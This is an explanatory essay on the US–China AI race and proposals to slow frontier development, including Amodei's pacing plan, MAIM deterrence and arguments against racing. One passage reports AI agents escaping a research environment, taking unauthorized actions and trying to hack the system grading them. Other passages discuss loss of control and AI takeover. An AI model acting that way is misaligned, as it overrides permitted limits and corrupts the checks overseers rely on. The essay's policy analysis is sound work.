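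On 15 September Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms were distilling America's closed models, whose inner workings their developers keep private. Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* that his answer was for Americans to develop more open-source AI. He also described Anthropic's Mythos model as a step toward AGI. American open models might well win users from Chinese ones. But anyone can download open models, including the Chinese military, so a government that expected AGI to decide the rivalry with China would not want its companies to publish models close to AGI.

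In an interview published on 3 October, Bessent said, "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese," but when asked about executives who wanted regulation, he replied that "they should slow down". Stan (2026) reported in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that he thought the laboratories should take responsibility for the risks themselves. A month's delay sets a company back by a month whether the company chooses it or a law requires it. Bessent could answer that when one American company slows down, others carry on and the country keeps its lead, but that would not hold if all the leading companies took his advice.

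Bessent saw rivalry as compatible with talking to Beijing. At the time, the administration was preparing to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. He had said in May that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the Chinese were interested in discussing guardrails because America was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On this account, a lead has diplomatic as well as military and commercial uses. His warning that nothing else would matter also came weeks before Trump was due to meet Xi, when he had reason, as Treasury secretary, to sound resolute.

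Many in Congress agree with him about the stakes. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a hearing in June showed support in both parties for keeping the lead. Two weeks later Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" of the contest and China the "supervillain" (*US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). This agreement shows how widely politicians hold the belief, but it isn't evidence about what a lead would do.

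### Turning a better model into usable power

A country needs factories, budgets and training before an AI model can change what its army can do. James Fearon makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Even if AGI had a brilliant plan for drone swarms, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the military would have to make thousands of decisions about how to store, repair and command the drones. People in different parts of the organization would have different goals and information. Fearon concludes that AI may give the largest military advantage to whichever country best reorganizes its defense industry, and that its ability to do so depends more on its government and society than on its models.

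The 2021 commission's own complaint supports him. Most indexes of AI development ranked the United States ahead of China at the time, yet Schmidt and Work wrote that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The government was failing to use technology that American companies already had.

The Gulf War also fits this account better than Aschenbrenner's. The coalition's weapons had taken decades to design, buy and practice with, and the United States spent months moving half a million troops to the region. These delays would shrink if superintelligence could also run factories and build the robots that staffed them, and Aschenbrenner expected something like this. But mining, power generation and weapons testing cannot double their pace every month just because software does.

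Cyberattacks are the main exception. A model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software can be used as soon as training ends, without a factory to build anything. Fearon accepts that a state might gain a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a while, if it could disable an enemy's communications and sensors and remove every intrusion from its own, but he does not know whether this is realistic. He thinks that if both sides had such tools, war might become less likely, because no commander could be confident that a complicated operation would work.

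### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Another problem with the decisive-advantage version is that the United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that most discussions of military AGI leave this out. A country with far better drones than its enemy may still be unable to invade if the enemy can destroy its cities in return.

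Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics by letting a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Before 1945, the stronger side usually won a war between great powers. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

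AGI could undo this by allowing a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or by providing a nearly perfect defense. Aschenbrenner thinks such a strike is possible. According to Goldstein and Salib, he claims that superintelligence would use sensors to find the weapons and billions of tiny drones to disable them.

Fearon doubts it because the attacker would need to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of warheads, then hit them all before anyone could respond. Suppose the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 13 percent. With a 99.9 percent chance for each weapon, it rises to about 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that a weapon survives and could destroy a city. The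 attacker also could not be sure of these figures, because nobody can rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy.

The defender can also respond by adding decoys, moving weapons at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Against a missile shield, it can use missiles that change course or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country. Russia began work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that can bypass missile defenses, without any threat from AGI. Fearon acknowledges that an AI able to control the minds of enemy leaders would defeat all these measures, but he considers such an AI fanciful.

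He also objects to arguments based on the assumption that AGI could do anything the laws of physics permit. If a machine could have godlike powers, he writes, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. The sensible course would be to stop everyone from building it.

These arguments are strong against the claim that the first country to reach AGI could conquer a nuclear power, but they do less to show that a lead would be unimportant. Fearon grants that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Goldstein and Salib observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities for Ukraine. They conclude that if America lost the race and deterrence held, it would lose "the power to police the globe"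 but could still defend its own territory. That would be a serious loss to Taiwan and other countries that rely on American protection, but it is much less than national extinction, and it supports ordinary military competition better than an emergency program to reach AGI first.

The years from 1945 to 1949 offer a partial test of the decisive-advantage view, since the United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. It did not use them to dictate terms to the world. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the Communists won the civil war in China. A defender of the view could reply that America had only about 50 bombs in 1948, that its leaders chose not to threaten Moscow with them, and that a bomb cannot help design a better bomb, whereas AI may help design better AI. The episode doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that a four-year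 lead in atomic weapons brought less control than one might expect.

Even if Fearon is right, leaders may act on a belief in decisive advantage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that states could enter an all-out race that endangers the United States if they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps worries more about a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have. She suggests that faster and more open development might therefore be safer. The United States lived through such a period of uncertainty at the end of the 1950s.

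### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials had reason to be alarmed, because their own ICBM, the Atlas, did not fly its full range until late 1958. They concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have many more missiles than the United States, a prospect that became known as the missile gap.

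| Source and date | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| US intelligence estimate, August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| The columnist Joseph Alsop, August 1958 | 1,000 in 1961, against 70 American |
| US intelligence estimate, February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| US intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Most later accounts of the force in 1961 | 4 |

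By then the United States had dozens of ICBMs, with more missiles aboard submarines. There was a gap, but it was in America's favor.

The estimates were wrong because analysts had little evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union had deployed and relied heavily on how many its factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this error by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The first Soviet ICBM was a poor weapon because it needed an enormous launch pad and hours of fueling, so the Soviet government chose to build very few and wait for a better design. The Soviet Union invented the missile first but did not gain the striking power that Americans assumed would follow.

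Some Americans had reasons to believe the high figures. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election. President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not reveal the evidence without revealing the flights. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that it did not exist. The United States kept buying missiles anyway and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, whom Kennedy had appointed defense secretary, said the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

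This history supports part of Kreps's argument, since uncertainty did much of the harm. But satellites ended that uncertainty after building missiles faster had failed to do so. Outsiders can test any AI model that a Chinese company releases, whereas American analysts could not test Soviet missiles in 1958. But outsiders cannot test models that a laboratory keeps secret or see how well an army uses them.

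### A lag that was real

Britain's fear of the German air force in the 1930s had better grounds. It too began with some exaggeration, when Hitler falsely told visiting British ministers in March 1935 that his air force had already caught up with theirs. But Germany was building quickly, its government had openly rejected the limits on its armed forces, and by September 1939 it had roughly twice as many frontline aircraft as Britain. Politicians who had dismissed the warnings were wrong, and Britain would have been in great danger in 1940 if everyone had agreed with those politicians.

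The British were right that they lagged behind Germany in air power, but they overestimated the harm this would do. Planners expected bombing to kill 600,000 people in the first two months of war, but it killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. Britain survived without matching Germany bomber for bomber, partly because of radar. In February 1935 the physicist Robert Watson-Watt showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft miles away, and by 1939 a chain of radar stations stood along the coast. Radar let a smaller force of fighters meet the German bombers when they came, so Germany's lead gave it much less power over Britain than a count of aircraft would suggest.

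## The argument for holding a lead while slowing development

A government that fears both AI and a Chinese lead in AI has reason to slow development and reason to speed it up. Dario Amodei thinks a country with a lead can do some of both. If American companies would reach a dangerous level of capability nine months before Chinese ones, they could spend up to nine extra months making their systems safe without falling behind.

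### From "entente" to slowing down

Amodei wanted democracies to lead in AI long before he wanted them to slow down. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay mostly about the benefits of AI, proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up the contest in return for the same benefits. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The plan would work only if the coalition could control the AI it built.

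The idea of using part of the lead for safety came soon afterward. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, Amodei gave an interview to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, in which he gave the example of a country that was two years ahead and used six months of that time on safety. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) still favored limited rules while researchers looked for evidence that would justify stronger ones. He called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian states would keep going. But he thought denying them chips could hold them back for a few years, and that democracies could "spend" this buffer on building AI more carefully.

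### What changed his mind

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that a slight moderation was not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

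His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Patriot Post's *AI: Between Two Monsters* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a research environment and took thousands of unauthorized actions. Amodei writes that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that agents can misbehave in this way, but the internet takeover is a forecast. Amodei adds that other companies, including Anthropic, had similar but milder incidents.

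He did not support the pause that some researchers called for in 2023, because he did not see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers have plenty to study in current models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

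Amodei also worries about the harm delay would cause. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### The plan of September 2026

Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, employee-level access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents. Anthropic promised to take this step whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments, which they would need presumably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.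 The evaluators matter to the second and third steps because no company will hold back for long if it cannot check that its competitors are doing the same.

Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes the plan's central condition, that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes. If American companies slowed by more than that, Amodei argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He says he agrees with Scott Bessent that this would be a grave danger. His reasons are that the Chinese projects would run the risks of losing control that American companies were trying to avoid, and that if they got through those risks safely, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-controlled drones.

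Amodei would therefore protect the lead over China while using it to slow development. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop both smuggling and the remote use of data centers outside China. He also wanted action against unauthorized distillation and better security at AI companies. Anthropic had already argued for the chip controls in Senate testimony, where Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

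Amodei hopes these measures will let the United States negotiate from a position of strength. He says any agreement would have to be either highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. In an interview with CBS News, he suggested a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons as an example of a narrow enough agreement.

### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei again rejects stopping or pausing AI. He says that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He then turns the proposal into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026) describes them in detail in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

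| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess each frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Have agencies, or third parties they license, test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks, and let the government block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Put outsiders with employee-like access inside companies to check that safety practices work as described |
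| A speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | Let a qualified agency block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security |

In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, whereas a limit on computing power only slows the company down. Parekh points out that combining these thresholds with the power to block training comes close to requiring a license to train. Kapoor and Narayanan fear this kind of control, though Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

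Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and companies that complied could still be liable for harm. Anthropic has begun to apply some of the principles to itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on the next one, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Parekh reports. Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

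None of the five principles refers to the size of the American lead, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would be the same length whether China was two weeks or two years behind. To keep the slowdown within the lead, as Amodei wanted in September, somebody would have to adjust the rules as the gap changed.

### A lead as a stock of time

Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and both countries would normally progress at the same speed. If American companies slow to two-thirds of that speed and Chinese companies do not, the gap shrinks by a third of a month every month, and China catches up after 27 months. In that time the American companies make 18 months' worth of progress, so they gain nine months for safety work. If they stop completely instead, China catches up after nine months, and the American companies again gain nine months. They can choose when to use the extra time, but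 unless China slows down too, they cannot gain more than their original lead.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but by Anthropic's own estimate the American lead is less than a year. Tarun Chhabra, in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, puts it at six to nine months and estimates that it would be about 18 months if Chinese companies were not distilling American models. The measures against China are therefore essential to Amodei's plan, unless China also agrees to slow down.

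Distillation may also make the lead last longer than calculated above. Some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, and they will probably progress more slowly if the American models improve more slowly. An American slowdown would therefore shrink the lead less if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation.

The lead is useful only if someone can measure it. Because Chinese laboratories can keep models secret, American companies could believe they were nine months ahead when they were only three months ahead. The size of the lead may also depend on what is measured, since a country can be a year ahead in writing software and behind in robotics. A cautious government would leave a large margin for error, but a margin of three months would use up a third to a half of the lead that Chhabra describes.

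The companies that hold the lead also have to use it for safety, but they profit from staying ahead, and each has competitors at home. If Anthropic is only a few weeks ahead of OpenAI, it cannot slow down alone for the country's full nine-month lead without falling behind OpenAI, so the plan needs companies to coordinate. Amodei thinks a leading company can more easily persuade others to adopt good practices, but he acknowledges that its lead also speeds up the whole field. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic warned against "squandering our advantage", by which it meant making it easier for China to catch up. A country can also waste its lead by using it only to get further ahead.

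The Manhattan Project shows how easily this can happen. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project the next month. The United States was still at war with Japan, so its leaders had other reasons to continue, but they also kept up the pace that the race with Germany had justified.

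### Deterring a bid for superintelligence

A different proposal relies on the fear of attack to restrain states. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then chief executive of the data company Scale AI) set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state is about to build superintelligence, it might use it to dominate its rivals or might lose control of it. Either outcome could destroy the rivals, so they would sabotage the project first. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training runs, attack its power supply and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. A state that expects this has little reason to try to build superintelligence.

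Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think the major powers are already in this position, because data centers are large, fixed and easy to damage. To make it more stable, they propose that states tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, build data centers far from cities and consider inspections. They also want to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to build up domestic production of chips and drones. They oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would notice it and might attack it.

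Their proposal shares Amodei's premise that AI itself and a rival's AI are both dangerous. Amodei wants to widen the American lead to buy time, but under MAIM, a widening lead could provoke the sabotage. Bauschard makes a similar point, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

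*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, 2025) raises the main doubt about MAIM, which is whether states could see a bid for superintelligence coming and stop it. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training a chatbot or a superintelligence. The decisive advance might be a better algorithm, which a company could copy to another site. A cyberattack might then delay the project by only a few weeks, while bombing a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. The threat will not deter a state that doubts its rival would take that risk. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information and that the alternatives are worse. But poor information can also lead states to attack projects that were never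 a bid for dominance. A legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, checked by outsiders, might help by giving rivals something definite to look for.

### Whether slowing down gives the lead away

Amodei's competitors welcomed his first essay, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for his proposals. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that the plan threatens both ways to win the AI race. One is to make the open model that everyone else builds on, where China already leads. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open model, three billion times in six months. Amodei wants every new model to have an owner who can withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is impossible once anyone can download it. The other way to win is to reach superintelligence first, and slowing down would make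 that harder.

The point about open models is sound for the most capable ones. But thresholds set at the frontier would leave American companies free to give away weaker models, which could still compete with Qwen on price and convenience. On superintelligence, Amodei answers that the slowdown must never exceed the lead. This works if the lead is real and somebody measures it correctly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sees no room for a slowdown. The Patriot Post quotes him as saying that a policy that delayed American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. If a month mattered that much, an ordinary failed training run could also endanger the lead.

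The Patriot Post raises a better objection, that the United States would have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same. Amodei's limit reduces this risk, but if China refused, the United States would still lose whatever lead it gave up while waiting.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be so dangerous

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and wants democracies to keep strong enough defenses. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Amodei does not explain which capability China would lead in, by how much or for how long, or how a slightly better model would result in military domination. Bauschard, like Fearon, notes that a better model does not produce drones by itself. He argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if China could break into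 American weapons systems and the United States could not detect the attacks or recover from them.

Anthropic has answered part of this. Chhabra says a six-to-nine-month lead in cyber capabilities matters a great deal to national security. Amodei argued in his January essay that nobody knows which defenses will work against powerful AI, and he doubted that a country would use nuclear weapons to stop a drone swarm, even one that might conquer it. These are good reasons to avoid falling far behind, but they do not show that a lead of a few months would let China dominate anyone, and the plan aims to prevent even a small Chinese lead.

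Amodei's other reason is weaker. Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. Shultz also argues that American companies are hardly "carefully preventing" it themselves, and the incidents in Amodei's own essay support this. If Chinese and American developers are about equally careful, a Chinese lead still raises the military danger but does not make an accident more likely.

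### Who should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting AI companies design their own regulation. He notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public. He also questions the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fraction of an employee's pay would probably apply for a job there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

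Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at other companies, and Part 2 goes further: it would let agencies block training. Karpf also wrote that Amodei supports only regulation that favors Anthropic. That claim is harder to defend now that Amodei has proposed a legal wait four to six times as long as the company's own. But until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic decides how long it waits and can end the evaluators' access, so Karpf's objection still applies to everything the company has done so far.

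### How the plan looks from China

Stan reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, then quoted several experts who agreed. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually require cooperation with China but asks for restrictions to hold China back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecom expert Ma Jihua as saying that American companies want everyone else to slow down while they keep running. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, says Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

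A party newspaper is unlikely to print experts who defend Amodei, so their agreement proves little. Ma's prediction that no company would really slow down was also too strong, since Anthropic delayed a training run and OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Xiang is right, however, that Amodei wants to contain Chinese AI. Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". He can reply that a country may want both safety and an advantage, and that China will bargain more seriously if it cannot win. But an agreement to slow down together would also keep China in second place, which gives Beijing a reason to refuse until it has caught up.

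Some Chinese developers distrust Anthropic as much as Amodei distrusts the Chinese government. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his skills within a year. Liu writes that if he stopped, other companies would develop the same models anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it.

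## The argument that racing is the larger danger

Liu carries on because he thinks other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and American officials make a similar case for racing. If everyone reasons this way, nobody stops, even when they would all rather stop together. Some philosophers and strategists therefore think a race would be more dangerous than most of what its supporters hope to prevent.

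In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing narrowly. A state races if it shapes its frontier AI policy mainly to reach AGI before anyone else, so it avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. A race in this sense has a finish line, so they say there is no race for gross domestic product. A country that only wants better drones than its rival, or a larger share of the chip market, is not racing by this definition, and many of the arguments against racing do not apply to it.

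### Three ways a race could go wrong

Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe three dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of the AI they build.

At most one country can win the race, and it may not be the one now ahead. Rendall and colleagues think that only the US government is promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. Others dispute this, but if Rendall and colleagues are right, American talk of a race could persuade China to join one that it might win.

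A race could lead to war in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think, which may tempt them to let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and a state that was falling behind might want something similar. Governments also cannot count AI as they count missiles, so two rivals could each believe they were stronger and go to war expecting to win. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its command systems.

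Leaders who expect a rival to gain permanent dominance may also attack while they still can. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this is likely yet, because most leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centers. But the same disbelief leads governments to neglect the danger of losing control of AI. If a rival's AI visibly began to improve itself rapidly, leaders might start to take superintelligence seriously just when doing so was most likely to cause a war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also worries about what happens if either power thinks the other is close to superintelligence. He proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

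Unlike the other two dangers, loss of control would also harm the winner. Developers can build AGI faster if they do not try to make it safe, so a race gives them a reason to move people and money away from alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and joint research on safety harder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed deterring bids for superintelligence by sabotage, feared that officials might accept a chance of more than 10 percent of losing control rather than fall behind. They compared this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

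Aschenbrenner answered that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety, much as Amodei now proposes. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan works only if China does not attack before the United States succeeds and Washington then chooses to use its lead for alignment. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

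### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Both can end up less secure even though neither wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

In the 1960s, for example, the Soviet Union began to build missile defenses around Moscow. Interceptors cannot destroy a foreign city, but American planners feared that enough of them would weaken their country's ability to retaliate. Partly for this reason, the United States put several warheads on each missile to overwhelm the defenses. The Soviet Union then did the same, and by the 1980s each country faced thousands more warheads than before.

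AI may be even harder to judge from outside. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help its owner repair them or attack someone else. American officials might want superintelligence only to deter China, but Chinese officials would see a project that could disarm them and would have to guess its purpose. American advocates have not reassured them. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that Amodei's 2024 essay hoped for "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position when the Soviet Union collapsed.

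The security dilemma explains a rivalry only if both sides mainly want to be safe. British restraint would not have stopped Germany from building its air force in the 1930s, because Germany was not building it out of fear of the British one. Someone who believes that China wants AI for conquest can therefore accept Jervis's argument and still favor an American buildup.

### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

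Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who holds two beliefs common among supporters of a race should be afraid of one, though they do not defend either belief themselves. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and the leap would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand all this and care above all about their own survival.

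Consider what China would do if it knew that an American project was about to leave it defenseless. It would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The United States could avoid this in only three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
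- The United States might hide how far it had got. This would be difficult for a project that needed enormous data centers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- China might hold back because it expected to win. But then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Better security does not solve the problem, because if Chinese spies cannot steal the work, China can stop the project only by force. If they can steal it, China keeps pace and the United States loses its advantage.

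Anyone who believes AI could give one country a decisive advantage also has more reason to fear losing control of it. An AI system that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. Loss of control would also be more likely, because engineers would have little time during such a sudden leap to learn how to control each new version.

Even if the system stayed under human control, the company, project leader or security agency in charge would gain the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had gained over China. Katzke and Futerman think a country that raced in order to protect liberal democracy could lose that democracy this way, especially since it would have built the system quickly and in secret.

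This is a strong argument against Aschenbrenner, but it doesn't apply to people who expect AI to bring only ordinary military or commercial advantages. It also doesn't prove that racing is irrational for everyone who accepts its premises. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would race. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control. The United States will then go ahead because doing so seems less risky than holding back.

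The physicist Arthur Compton rejected this kind of calculation when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't require governments to be so selfless, because they say the 20 percent can change. If American restraint, with some means of checking on China, lowered it to 5 percent, even a purely selfish United States would hold back.

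### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Supporters of racing often call the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

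With these numbers, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Restraint is better whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11 percent, so the state needs very little trust in its rival. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that states could manage with imperfect ways of checking on each other.

The figure of 11 percent depends entirely on the payoffs, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the dispute about them easier to see by starting from a prisoner's dilemma and changing one payoff at a time:

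| Stage of the argument | Each state, if neither races | A state that races alone | A state that holds back alone | Each state, if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favor racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

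They lower the value of a race from 2 to 1 because they see at least five possible catastrophes, each of which could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm. AI could seize power, or people could misuse an AI that obeys them. A state could start a war to stop a rival's project. A series of smaller disruptions could add up to a collapse, or people could gradually hand over so much to AI systems that humans no longer govern themselves. If, for illustration, each catastrophe had an independent 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Solving alignment completely would remove the risk of AI seizing power but still leave about a 19 percent chance of at least one of the others.

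Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that the risks may not be fully independent. For instance, an AI that reliably obeys people may be easier to misuse. But addressing several of the dangers requires new laws, institutions or political agreements, which take time no matter how good the models become.

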